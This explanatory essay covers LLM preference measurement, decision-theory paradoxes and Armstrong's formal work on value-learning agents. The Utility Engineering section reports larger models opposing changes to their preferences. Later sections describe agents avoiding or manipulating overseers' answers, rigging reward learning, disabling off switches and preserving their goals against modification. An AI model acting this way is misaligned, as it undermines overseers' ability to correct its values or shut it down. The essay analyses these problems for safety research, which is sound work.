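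*Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic's constitution for Claude is over 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, roughly the length of a short book. That is far too short to define honesty or harm from scratch, so the document relies on a reader that already has those concepts, as the instruction "maximise pleasure" does. Anthropic's method therefore depends on the truth of something close to Barnett's claim that language models have learned a usable version of human judgement.

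The method also has to make a model act on that judgement. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that training is more likely to produce good values if the company explains the reasons behind its intentions, but admits that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Before the constitution was released, a user named Richard Weiss got one Claude model to recite a long description of its own values, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the text in training. The model had evidently learned the text, but reciting it doesn't show that the model had adopted the values it describes.

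*Claude's Constitution*, an online summary, describes an experiment in which Anthropic showed the constitution's full text to four Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview, and asked each of them 25 times whether they endorsed it. Such answers are weak evidence about what a model values, because training on the document would probably teach it to express agreement whatever its values, so disagreement would be more informative.

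### Measuring what models prefer

A participant in the discussion of Barnett's post had asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers.

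They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices, giving each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², that allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, the model is predicted to choose x about 84% of the time.

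The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the money pump, compared with a quarter for random preferences. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

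Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, though the answer to a direct question may be that a model has no such preference. This figure needs careful interpretation because it comes from fitting the curve a × ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(difference in b / a). A difference of 0.5 gives a rate of 1.6 to one when a is 1, but more than seven to one when a is 0.25. So a model can seem to have an extreme bias between countries because its utility rises only slightly with the number of lives saved.

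Other researchers have confirmed that the answers are consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models on the subjects of religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had set aside, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. But the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

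Mazeika and colleagues mainly studied stated preferences, meaning what a model says it would prefer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) looks at which real tasks models choose. It describes earlier work in which models' choices were only moderately coherent, and other work in which different models stated almost identical values but often did not act on them. The models agreed with one another much more than people do. Mazeika and colleagues had also found that larger models' utilities converge, and suspected that overlapping training data was the cause. Someone who thinks human values are a natural concept might see this agreement as support, though a faithful picture of human values would presumably include more of people's disagreements.

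A model can also be consistent across different questions but inconsistent when the same question is asked in different ways. If it always picks whichever option comes first, combining its answers from both orders makes it look indifferent, when its choice actually depends on the order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found a clear difference between making coherent economic choices and being unaffected by irrelevant features of the question. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that models' moral preferences looked less consistent when researchers used several phrasings instead of one. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) challenges the idea that a model has one set of values wherever people use it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that tests of this kind can help diagnose a trained system but do not show that it has a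 stable utility function.

These results make it hard to argue that language models' preferences are just noise, but they do not establish that a model acts on the preferences it reports. A system that had only learned which answers people tend to give could also produce a consistent ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that simple formulas could recover the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, which shows that the model represents something like the ranking. But it could do so without having any desires, just as GPT-4 can describe a villain's values without sharing them.

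Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which their preferences would be reversed. Larger models' answers were more opposed to changing their strongest preferences. The researchers stress that this does not show that current models actively resist such changes. But a model that acted on its stated preferences would try to stop its makers from changing them, including any preferences they had given it by mistake.

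## Changing a utility function to escape an unwelcome conclusion

People can make the opposite mistake and change their account of their own values whenever it leads to a conclusion they dislike. If human values are complex, any short description of them probably leaves something out, so a person who dislikes what a description implies can always say that it left out the value that would have prevented the problem. Sometimes she will be right. But according to the saying that the utility function is not up for grabs, she may not add a value merely because it would help. The only two exceptions are for error about what she wants and for inconsistency.

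Each claim also limits the misuse of the other. Someone who remembered only that the utility function is not up for grabs might cling to a formula she once announced, however horrible its results, forgetting that human values are complex and the formula was probably incomplete. If she remembered only that values are complex, she could add a new term for every awkward case without asking whether she really has those values. It is hard to tell a correction to an incomplete formula from a term invented to escape an awkward case, because in both situations a person says "I also care about that."

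### Regret and the Allais paradox

In the Allais paradox, many people choose $24,000 for certain over a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and then choose a 33% chance of $27,000 over a 34% chance of $24,000. No utility function over amounts of money fits both choices, because the second pair of options is a 34% chance of playing the first pair.

Allais's own version had larger prizes. People choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* reports that researchers have found the usual pattern, choosing the safer option first and the riskier one second, under many conditions. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Allais Paradox* (2008) looked up an analysis of the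 experiments and found that in 43% of them, the most popular answer was to gamble both times.

Yudkowsky turned the inconsistency into a money pump. At noon, someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends unless it shows 34 or less. Five minutes later, the player gets $24,000 if a switch is set to A, or a 33/34 chance of $27,000 if it is set to B. The switch starts at A. Before noon, the player prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the game continues after the roll, she prefers the certain $24,000, so she pays another penny to move it back. One commenter objected that a player who knew her own preferences would foresee this and leave the switch at A.

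Needing the money can explain choosing a certain $24,000 over a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but not then choosing a 33% chance of $27,000 over a 34% chance of $24,000. Someone who will die without a $20,000 operation should take the certain $24,000, but she should also take the 34% chance in the second choice, because it makes her more likely to live. *Zut Allais!* (Yudkowsky, 2008) advises treating utility as the logarithm of a person's total wealth, and taking the safer option both times if $24,000 would double that wealth. That example is wrong by Yudkowsky's own formula, under which the safer option is better only for someone with less than about $550.

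Other commenters wanted to count regret as part of the outcome. A player who gambles and loses in the first case has given up a guaranteed $24,000 and may have to explain this to people, whereas one who loses in the second case can tell herself that she would probably have lost anyway. One commenter said he might well gamble if he could keep a loss private.

Suppose $24,000 has a utility of 1, $27,000 has a utility of 1.1, and regret subtracts r from the utility of getting nothing. The first gamble is then worth (33 × 1.1 − r)/34, which is less than 1 if r is more than 2.3. In the second case there is no regret, and 0.33 × 1.1 = 0.363 is more than 0.34. So both choices are consistent if regret subtracts more than 2.3 times the utility of $24,000. The same regret also prevents the money pump. The player knows before noon that if she ends up at B and loses, she will have passed up a certain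 $24,000, so she does not pay to move the switch.

The repair works, but it also affects her other choices. If r is 2.5, she should refuse to give up a certain $24,000 for an even chance of something four times as valuable to her. Yudkowsky accepts that people may pay for a feeling of certainty if that is what they want, but he then asks them to imagine that 24,000 lives are at stake instead of $24,000. If every life counts equally, gambling on 27,000 lives is better on average, and regret can justify refusing only if it is worse than 75,000 deaths (33 × 27,000 − 34 × 24,000). Hardly anyone who mentions regret can mean that, so people who still want to play safe with lives must have some other reason.

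### Pettigrew and Buchak on redescription

Another reason is that people may care about risk itself. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, holds that a rational person can give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. Under her rule, the value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus each successive improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r represents the person's attitude to risk.

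Buchak's example is Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². Suppose she faces Allais's original choices, and her utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. The first gamble is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so she takes the certain million, which is worth 1. In the second case, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so she takes the chance of $5 million. She makes the usual choices without any regret, whereas an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with her utilities would choose the gamble that includes $5 million both times. The usual choices in the $24,000 version would require a different r.

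Pettigrew thinks Rhoda maximises ordinary expected utility after all. He treats the gamble that produced an outcome as part of that outcome. The outcome's new utility is its contribution to Rhoda's value for the gamble, divided by its probability. Suppose a gamble has a 30% chance of utility 3, a 30% chance of utility 5 and a 40% chance of utility 6. Rhoda values it at 3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14. Pettigrew's new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and their ordinary expected value is also 4.14.

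Buchak had doubted that any consistent redescription of this kind was possible, but concedes that Pettigrew found one. In it, however, the best of the three outcomes has the lowest utility. Worse, the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. If we subtract 3 from all of Rhoda's original utilities, her preferences stay the same, but Pettigrew's utilities become 0, 2.2 and 1.2, and the best outcome ranks above the worst. So if there is a fact about which of these outcomes Rhoda prefers, Pettigrew's utilities do not represent it.

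She also says that if we can divide outcomes as finely as we like and give them any utilities, then "too much is up for grabs," and we can attribute almost any values and beliefs to a person. But if we restrict redescription enough to prevent this, she had argued, we cannot represent people like Rhoda. Pettigrew's method avoids both problems, but only by using utilities that are hard to recognise as anything Rhoda cares about.

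Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, defends redescribing outcomes without limit and thinks much of the dispute is verbal. Economists want to predict how people buy and sell, so they need utility to depend on something like money. Philosophers usually want utility to include everything an agent ultimately cares about. Their theory then fits any behaviour. Schwarz thinks this is correct, because someone's only aim could be to behave in exactly that way. He rejects the philosopher John Broome's rule that two outcomes are different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. He thinks a woman with an irrational preference still does what she should given that preference, and that the fault is in what she wants.

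If Schwarz is right, no theorem can rule out a regret term. But a utility function with a regret term can be mathematically acceptable and still describe a person inaccurately. To show that a woman minds regret 2.3 times as much as she would enjoy $24,000, we need evidence about her, and the fact that this assumption avoids an unwelcome conclusion is not evidence that it is true.

### Pascal's mugging and a ceiling on utility

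Pascal's mugging is a problem for anyone whose utility function has no upper limit. In the version in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a man in the street asks for $5. He says our universe is a simulation and threatens to step outside it and create a huge number of suffering people if he doesn't get the money. Threats raise a separate question, since people who never give in to them may receive fewer. A version in which he promises to save lives instead avoids that question.

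A woman values every life equally, and she knows a charity that saves one life for every $5,000, so giving it $5 would save a thousandth of a life on average. A man asks her for the $5 and promises to save 10³⁰ people in return. She thinks there is one chance in 10²⁰ that he is telling the truth. The expected number saved is therefore 10¹⁰, so she should give him the money. If she decides that his story is even less likely, he can promise to save more people. Unless her confidence in him falls as fast as his promises grow, some number will be big enough, and anyone who knows this can take her money.

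A ceiling on utility stops the man from winning just by promising to save more lives. Suppose her utility for saving N lives is u(N) = 1 − exp(−N/10¹⁰). One life is then worth about 10⁻¹⁰, and the charity's thousandth of a life about 10⁻¹³. Since the man can never offer her more than 1, she refuses any promise that she thinks has less than a one in 10¹³ chance of being true. She would still pay for a large enough promise if she gave it one chance in a billion, so the ceiling protects her only if she doubts him enough.

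The same formula applies to every other decision about lives. Under it, saving the first billion lives is worth about 0.095, and saving a billion more after the first 100 billion is worth about 0.0000043, which is smaller by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Suppose it is equally likely that nobody has been saved and that 100 billion people have been. She can prepare to save 50,000 people in the first case or a billion people in the second. Under the formula, preparing to save the 50,000 has the higher expected value. If she is sure that she would choose the billion, the formula does not describe her values, however well it deals with the mugger.

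In some decisions, the 22,000 makes no difference. If 100 billion people are safe whatever she does, the formula shrinks the value of all further rescues by the same factor, so her choices between them do not change. But with other bounded functions, such as N/(N + 10¹⁰), whether she should accept a gamble can depend on how many people others saved long ago. Philosophers call this kind of problem the Egyptology objection, because a person might have to study the welfare of the ancient Egyptians before deciding what to do today.

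The exponential formula avoids that difficulty only when she is comparing lives with other lives. Suppose she also values a painting, and its utility stays the same however many people she saves. If she would let one person die to preserve it before she has rescued anyone, she should let 22,000 die for it after the first 100 billion rescues. Many people who would welcome a ceiling on utility as an answer to the mugger would find this hard to accept.

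Some consequences of the ceiling are attractive, though. With it, saving 8 billion people for certain has an expected utility of 0.55, compared with 0.49 for a coin toss that would save 40 billion or nobody. Many people would agree that the certain option is better, and they can hold that view without having heard of the mugger.

"Uncommon Utilitarianism #3" also offers support from introspection. When its writer tries to imagine an ideal world, each improvement seems to add less than the one before, as if the world were approaching a best possible state. By contrast, someone who valued only paperclips could always improve a world by adding more. This is the right kind of evidence because it does not come from the mugging. A commenter wondered, though, whether it only reflects people's tendency to get used to what they have.

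The writer places the limit very high, though not wildly above the best future they hope superintelligent AI could bring, so this evidence does not support a formula that nearly reaches its limit at 100 billion lives. A higher limit also gives less protection against the mugger. If we replace 10¹⁰ in the formula with 10⁵⁰, saving 100 billion people no longer noticeably changes the value of saving the next billion, but she should then pay the mugger unless his chance of telling the truth is below one in 10⁵³. Another commenter similarly complained that a limit low enough to be practical looks like a failure to respond to large numbers, while an enormous one is much like having no limit.

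She could instead keep her values and ignore tiny probabilities. Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* explains why this is difficult. Carlsmith would rather have a 50% chance of saving five people than save one for certain. To be consistent, he should keep that preference when both rescues also depend on ten more coins all landing heads, so that he is choosing between one chance in 2,048 of saving five people and one chance in 1,024 of saving one. A rule that ignores small chances will at some point reverse the preference as more coins are added, much as in the Allais paradox.

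### Two hundred thousand birds

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked three groups of people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read about 2,000 birds, another about 20,000 and the third about 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Yudkowsky's *Scope Insensitivity* treats it as an error and discusses two explanations. People may picture one bird and pay according to how the picture makes them feel, or they may pay enough to feel that they have done their duty.

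The same pattern appears in another study he cites, in which people would pay $3.78 to remove a small risk of death from drinking water and $15.23 to remove a risk 600 times as large.

The bird survey is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Critics including the economist Michael Hanemann pointed out that it also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, which sound like similar amounts. Richard Carson reviewed surveys of this kind in 1997 and found that most detected higher payments for larger benefits. Nobody in the bird survey contradicted themselves, because each person answered only one version of the question.

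A defender can go further and say that the respondents made no mistake, because they do not value birds in proportion to their number. Economists similarly assume that each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. But this explanation does not work if people care about how many birds there are in the world. Suppose there are 10 million birds, and their value to someone is the logarithm of their number. Saving 200,000 is then still about 99 times as valuable as saving 2,000, because both are small changes to a large total.

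The value of saving another bird would have to fall with the number that the respondent personally saves. She could care about that number, for example because she wants to feel that she has helped. But then she should care very little about birds that other people save, and she should be almost as pleased to rescue 2,000 as 200,000. Some respondents might accept this description of themselves, but others would be embarrassed and say that they had been thinking about the birds. For those respondents, "people err" is the better explanation.

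Even if it is an error, somebody has to decide which answer to correct. The group that paid $80 for 2,000 birds valued each one at four cents, which would make 200,000 birds worth $8,000. The group that paid $88 for 200,000 valued each one at about a twentieth of a cent, which would make 2,000 birds worth 88 cents. Yudkowsky's slogan "shut up and multiply" supports raising the second group's answer to $8,000. It means that people should multiply their concern for one individual by the number in danger, even if their feelings do not grow to match.

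In 2010, Dai replied with the LessWrong post "Shut Up and Divide?" He had also noticed that his feelings did not match the numbers, but he had corrected them in the other direction. Because his concern for humanity as a whole was limited, he had concluded that it was crazy to care much about a random stranger. Both strategies seemed to have worked. Yudkowsky had devoted his life to helping humanity, while Dai could easily ignore news of a possible injustice to a stranger. Dai asked what principle could decide between the two, without claiming that dividing was right. He also asked why people should derive their values from their strong reaction to one person's suffering rather than their weak reaction to the suffering of millions.

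He also asked whether people should keep their scope insensitivity, as they keep their boredom. *[SEQ RERUN] Scope Insensitivity*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, quotes Dai's 2009 comparison with films. Few people would pay 100 times as much to see a film 100 times as to see it once, and nobody calls that a mistake. Anyone who argues for multiplying the value of one life by the number of lives therefore has to explain why the same argument does not apply to films.

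A plausible explanation is that a rescue matters to the person rescued, whose death is no less bad for her because she is one of a hundred, while the hundredth viewing of a film matters only to a viewer who has stopped enjoying it. This is a reason, independent of the survey, to count lives equally. But it does not oblige anyone to pay $8,000 for birds, because a person can count the birds equally and still care more about her own family than about all of them. Someone who divides has to accept that a child drowning in front of her hardly matters. Most people reject that, and most also reject giving away nearly everything they own, so they cannot decide which attitude to change by arithmetic alone.

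### Telling a correction from a convenient revision

These disputes suggest that anyone who wants to add a value to the description of what she cares about should ask whether she would have any reason to believe in it if the awkward case had never come up. She would have a reason to count regret, because people avoid it in many ordinary decisions. A ceiling on utility has some support from introspection and from people's reluctance to gamble with everyone's lives. The case for it would be much weaker if its only attraction were that it defeats the mugger or blocks Vann McGee's infinite series of bets. One commenter compared bounding utility for that reason to deciding that there must be a largest whole number because the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − … has no definite sum.

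She can also ask whether she accepts what the new value implies in other cases, especially when she would have to give something up for it. The regret term becomes hard to accept at 75,000 deaths, and the ceiling at 22,000 lives for a painting. She may find that she holds the value only in a weaker form, like someone who would pay ten dollars to avoid regret but not ten thousand. The weaker form may be a genuine correction, but it may not be enough to avoid the conclusion she disliked.

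Finally, she can ask whether she would keep the value if she forgot which conclusion it was meant to prevent. She can't forget at will, but she can write down how she would make a range of choices before working out what they imply, or ask a friend to describe the disputed case with the details changed. If she supports a ceiling when the topic is Pascal's mugging but drops it when the topic is famine relief, she is probably using it as an excuse. The next section describes conservation of expected ethics, a formal rule with a similar purpose.

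None of these questions is decisive. Some real values only show up in strange cases, and a person might not notice how much she cares about reality until someone describes an experience machine. The last question can also give false reassurance, because a convenient revision that has fully taken hold will also last after the person forgets the reason for it. A man who talked himself out of caring about his brother ten years ago may no longer remember why, and may sincerely say that he does not care.

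### Intuitions about conclusions as evidence

The best defence of changing a principle to escape a conclusion is that people's dislike of the conclusion is evidence about what they value. People have no direct access to their utility functions, so if a principle implies something that horrifies them, their horror is a reason to doubt that the principle ever described their values. Adjusting principles to fit judgements about cases is also half of the search for reflective equilibrium.

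Allais took a similar view of rationality itself. He spoke of an "experimental definition of rationality," which Mongin (2019) interprets as letting experiments determine which hypotheses are normatively sustainable. On this approach, if careful people keep making Allais's choices, that counts against the axiom as well as the people. Yudkowsky answers that intuitions are direct evidence about how human minds work but only indirect evidence about which choices are wise. That is a good reply when the question is which strategy will save more lives, but it is less convincing when the question is what a person wants, because that question is largely about how her mind works.

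The reply is even stronger in the case of the mugger. Von Neumann and Morgenstern define a person's utilities by her choices between gambles. If no prize would persuade her to pay $5 for one chance in 10²⁰ of getting it, then no prize is worth more than 10²⁰ times as much to her as the $5, so her utilities already have a ceiling. She has not changed her utility function to escape the conclusion, because her refusal is part of what determines the function.

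But her other choices also help determine her utility function. Suppose she would always exchange a chance of saving some number of people for half the chance of saving five times as many, as Carlsmith would for one person and five. She starts with one person saved for certain, which she values more than $5. After 67 exchanges, each of which she preferred to make, she has less than one chance in 10²⁰ of saving 5⁶⁷ people. Those preferences imply that she should pay the mugger, but she refuses. No utility function fits both the exchanges and the refusal, so the exception for inconsistency applies, and she has as much right to give up one of the exchanges as to give up the refusal.

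Her refusal is weak evidence that her utility has a ceiling if she would probably have refused without one. Suppose she distrusts strangers who ask for money, so she would refuse 90% of the time even if her utility had no ceiling, and 99% of the time if it had one. Her refusal then multiplies the odds of a ceiling by only 1.1. She could learn more by imagining that the probability is exactly one in 10²⁰ and that nobody is trying to cheat her. If she would still keep her $5, distrust can't be the reason.

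## A formal account of agents that influence their own values

An agent that learns its values could use its present values to steer which values it will come to hold. Armstrong (2015) called this motivated value selection and, in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, worked out when an agent would have a reason to do it. For example, a machine that learns its values by asking people could ask only those likely to give the answers it prefers, just as a person who dislikes a conclusion can ask for advice only from friends likely to reject it.

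Such an agent cannot start without any values, because it would then have no reason to do anything, including learn. So it already wants some things while it is finding out what else to want. It might question people when they are tired, or phrase its questions to get the answer it prefers. It could also choose which examples to ask about. People react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, though the two cases are formally similar. If the agent has to generalise from a few simple cases, it could ask about the one more likely to produce the answer it prefers.

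### Uncertainty about the correct utility function

Armstrong's agent has a set of possible utility functions and does not know which is correct. He does not assume that there are moral truths. "Correct" only means that the agent's design tells it to adopt that function, given what happens in the world, such as what its programmer says. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w)]  (1)

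- a is one of the actions open to the agent, and e is all the evidence it has so far.
- w is a world, meaning a full account of how things turn out, including what people tell the agent. P(w | e, a) is the probability of that world given the evidence and the action.
- u is one of the possible utility functions, and u(w) is the number it gives to world w.
- C(u) is the statement that u is correct, and P(C(u) | w) is the probability of that statement in world w.
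- Σ_w and Σ_u mean that the agent adds up the results for every world and every utility function.

To evaluate an action, the agent scores each world that might follow from it by every candidate utility function, weights each score by the probability that the function is correct in that world, and averages over the possible worlds.

### Cake or Death

Armstrong's example takes its name from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the correct utility function counts cakes and a 50% chance that it counts deaths. It can first ask its programmer, whose answer will settle which function is correct. If it hears "cake", it will bake one, and if it hears "death", it will kill three people. If it does not ask, it will also kill three people, because three deaths have an expected utility of 1.5 and one cake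 has an expected utility of only 0.5.

A small change to equation (1) makes the agent refuse to ask. Suppose a designer replaces P(C(u) | w) with P(C(u) | e, a), the probability that u is correct given the evidence and the action. The agent doesn't know what the answer will be, so this is 0.5 for both functions, even in the world where the programmer has just said "cake". Asking then scores 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1, and not asking scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The agent judges its future self's actions by its current values, so it expects a worse result if its values change. Armstrong says the mistake is obvious here but easy to make without noticing.

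Equation (1) removes this mistake. The agent gives the cake its full value in the world where the programmer says "cake", and likewise for the deaths, so asking scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. But if the agent has worked out in advance that the programmer will say "cake", asking leads to one cake for certain and scores 1, while not asking still scores 1.5.

| | Asking | Not asking |
|---|---|---|
| **Present values, either answer equally likely** | 1 | 1.5 |
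| **Equation (1), either answer equally likely** | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Equation (1), agent foresees "cake"** | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Same, but it could make three cakes or cause one death** | 3 | 1.5 |

In the third case, the agent knows what it would hear and kills three people anyway, because its values change only if somebody tells it. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability. A manager who suspects that her lawyer would forbid a deal may avoid asking him. In the last case, the agent is just as biased in the other direction. It would give up anything worth less than 1.5 to hear an answer it already knows.

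### Conservation of expected ethics

This trick does not work with factual beliefs. If a doctor thinks there is a 40% chance that a test will raise her probability of a disease to 75%, and a 60% chance that it will lower it to 5%, then her probability now should be 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 33%. In general, if o is a possible observation and h is a hypothesis, P(h) = P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not o) × P(not o). The right-hand side is the weighted average of her possible future probabilities, so she cannot expect a test to raise or lower her probability on average without already having reason to change it.

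Armstrong proposed the same rule for values and called it conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and every action a,

E(P(C(u) | a)) = P(C(u))  (2)

where E means the average the agent expects. The agent can still learn a great deal. Asking may move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or to 1, provided that the agent considers the two results equally likely. But if it is sure that the programmer would say "cake", it must already give "cake" a probability of 1. It will then bake the cake whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet.

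Equation (2) is still too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out before it acts whether cakes or deaths are the easy option. If it learns nothing about its values, it will make three of whatever is easy, for a score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose it expects its programmer, if asked, to say that "the moral value is the hard one". After hearing this, it would make one of the hard option and score 1, so it would rather not ask.

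This agent obeys equation (2), because the programmer's remark treats cakes and deaths alike. Before the agent learns which is easy, the probability of each utility function stays at 0.5 whether it asks or not. What asking changes is the link between fact and value. If it asks and then learns that deaths are easy, it will be certain that cakes are right, but if it does not ask, it will still be undecided. Armstrong therefore required the rule to hold given any fact h:

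E(P(C(u) | h, a)) = P(C(u) | h)  (3)

An agent that foresees the remark must already believe that cakes are right if deaths are easy. It will make whichever option is hard and score 1 either way.

An agent that follows equations (1) and (3) never avoids free information about its values, but it seeks that information only when the answer might improve its decision. A designer could add a desire to know its own values, but the agent would then have a reason to avoid some answers again. For example, it might avoid a person whom it expected to contradict its earlier advisers, since she would make it less sure of what it had learned. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that satisfied equation (3), and thought the rule might be too strict to be useful unless it covered fewer facts.

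### Manipulation that the rule allows

A year later, Armstrong found a different problem. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016) shows that an agent could manipulate people's answers without biasing its expected values. If it thinks two answers are equally likely, it could build a robot that rewires people's brains to answer at random, or one that works out what people are about to say and rewires them to say the opposite. In both cases, the expected probability of each answer is still one half.

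Equation (3) would forbid both robots if its facts included what people would have said if left alone. If they would have said "cake", asking them makes "cake" certain, random rewiring leaves its probability at one half, and the second robot makes it impossible. But a designer might find people's untouched opinions very hard to define, and Armstrong had already suggested that some facts might have to be left out.

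*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two properties of a learning process. The process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with on average. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent does not control. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. In one of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can change the goal to a win for the other side. Whether or not it does, there is a 50% chance that the goal will be a win for white and a 50% chance that it will be a win for black, so the process is unriggable. The program still changes the goal,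 because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

The main example is a child who asks a parent which career to value. A banker's career would give the child a reward of 10 and a doctor's a reward of 1. If the parents agree, the child learns a fact by asking either of them. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows this, the child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother also reduces the reward by 1, whatever the child ends up valuing. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, although asking the father would have avoided a pure loss by the standards of either career.

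Armstrong and colleagues trained simple programs on a version of this example in which the program moves around a small grid. When the program had the information that both parents would say "doctor", it asked neither, left its goal undecided and pursued the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the doctor's goal.

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues suggest tying the goal to something the agent cannot affect. If people tell a machine to maximise whatever reward they will write in an envelope in an hour's time, it can write the message itself. If they tell it to maximise the reward they would have written had they never switched it on, forging a message does not help it learn what that reward would have been. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want the guarantee have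 to decide a good deal in advance. If they get something wrong, they will want to be able to modify the process.

An uninfluenceable process is not necessarily sensible, either. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, including the chess program that reverses its goal, there is an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour, perhaps with strange reward functions. Somebody still has to choose what an agent learns from, because the rules only limit how it may learn.

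### The indifferent agent

In the second half of his 2015 paper, Armstrong dropped the probabilities and described an agent that has one utility function at a time and does not care whether that function changes. The idea came from his earlier work on off switches. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it will achieve less if switched off. Armstrong proposed adjusting the machine's utility function so that it values being switched off exactly as much as staying on.

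To apply this to values, suppose the agent is maximising u and receives a signal to maximise v instead. The signal nearly always gets through but has a tiny chance of failing for good, so there is a definite answer to how well the agent would have done if its goal had not changed. When the signal does get through, the agent's utility becomes

v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u)

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. Here, u → v means that the change happened and u → u that it failed. The second term takes away what the agent expects to gain from its new goal, and the third compensates it for what it expected from the old one.

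Suppose a floor-cleaning robot expects 10 units of utility if it keeps cleaning floors, and its owner is about to make it a window cleaner. Let v be its utility from cleaning windows. If it expects v to be 3, its new utility is v − 3 + 10, which it expects to equal 10. If it expects v to be 50, its new utility is v − 50 + 10, which it also expects to equal 10. So it has no reason to block the change or speed it up. After the change, the two corrections are fixed numbers that don't affect its choices, so it acts to maximize v. The calculation works only if the utilities the robot can achieve have a limit.

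This indifference makes the robot plan as though it will clean floors for ever. If it can clean a floor today for 5 units or wait until tomorrow for 6, it will wait, even if it knows that by tomorrow it will care only about windows and the floor will stay dirty. It would also smash every window in the building to get the floors slightly cleaner today. Armstrong accepts that a truly indifferent agent must behave this way, though he calls it a possibly undesirable feature. He also reports a worry raised by Soares and others that such an agent might let the equipment for changing its values break, or build other machines that lack it.

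*Proper value learning through indifference* explains why one might still prefer an indifferent agent to one that wants to improve its values. Nobody knows what the second kind of agent would regard as the most efficient way to improve them. With indifference, designers can add a desire for improvement separately and control how strong it is. But *Learning desiderata* points out that the indifferent agent violates conservation of expected ethics. This follows from Armstrong's own proof that the agent does not mind which of two new goals it gets. If pushing its owner towards one of them would make the floors even slightly cleaner today, the agent will do so. It may therefore manipulate people incidentally, while pursuing its current goal, though not for the sake of its future values.

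Indifference also leaves open which signals the agent should accept and whether the values it ends up with are good. Armstrong calls the second question the much bigger part of the problem.

### Goal preservation and its exceptions

An agent that is certain of its utility function satisfies conservation of expected ethics trivially, because it gives that function a probability of 1 whatever it does. It has nothing to learn about its values, and it usually has the same reason to protect them as the woman who refused the pill that would make her care only about stamps. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, expected nearly every sufficiently powerful AI to reason this way. A machine that loves books, for example, should guard against an arsonist who might make it want to burn them. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes drives as tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted,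 and Armstrong's correction terms are an attempt to counteract the drive to protect one's values.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for the time its stored utility function equals zero. It might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or the agent might gain by showing others that it has changed, as when it adds a desire for revenge to deter attackers.

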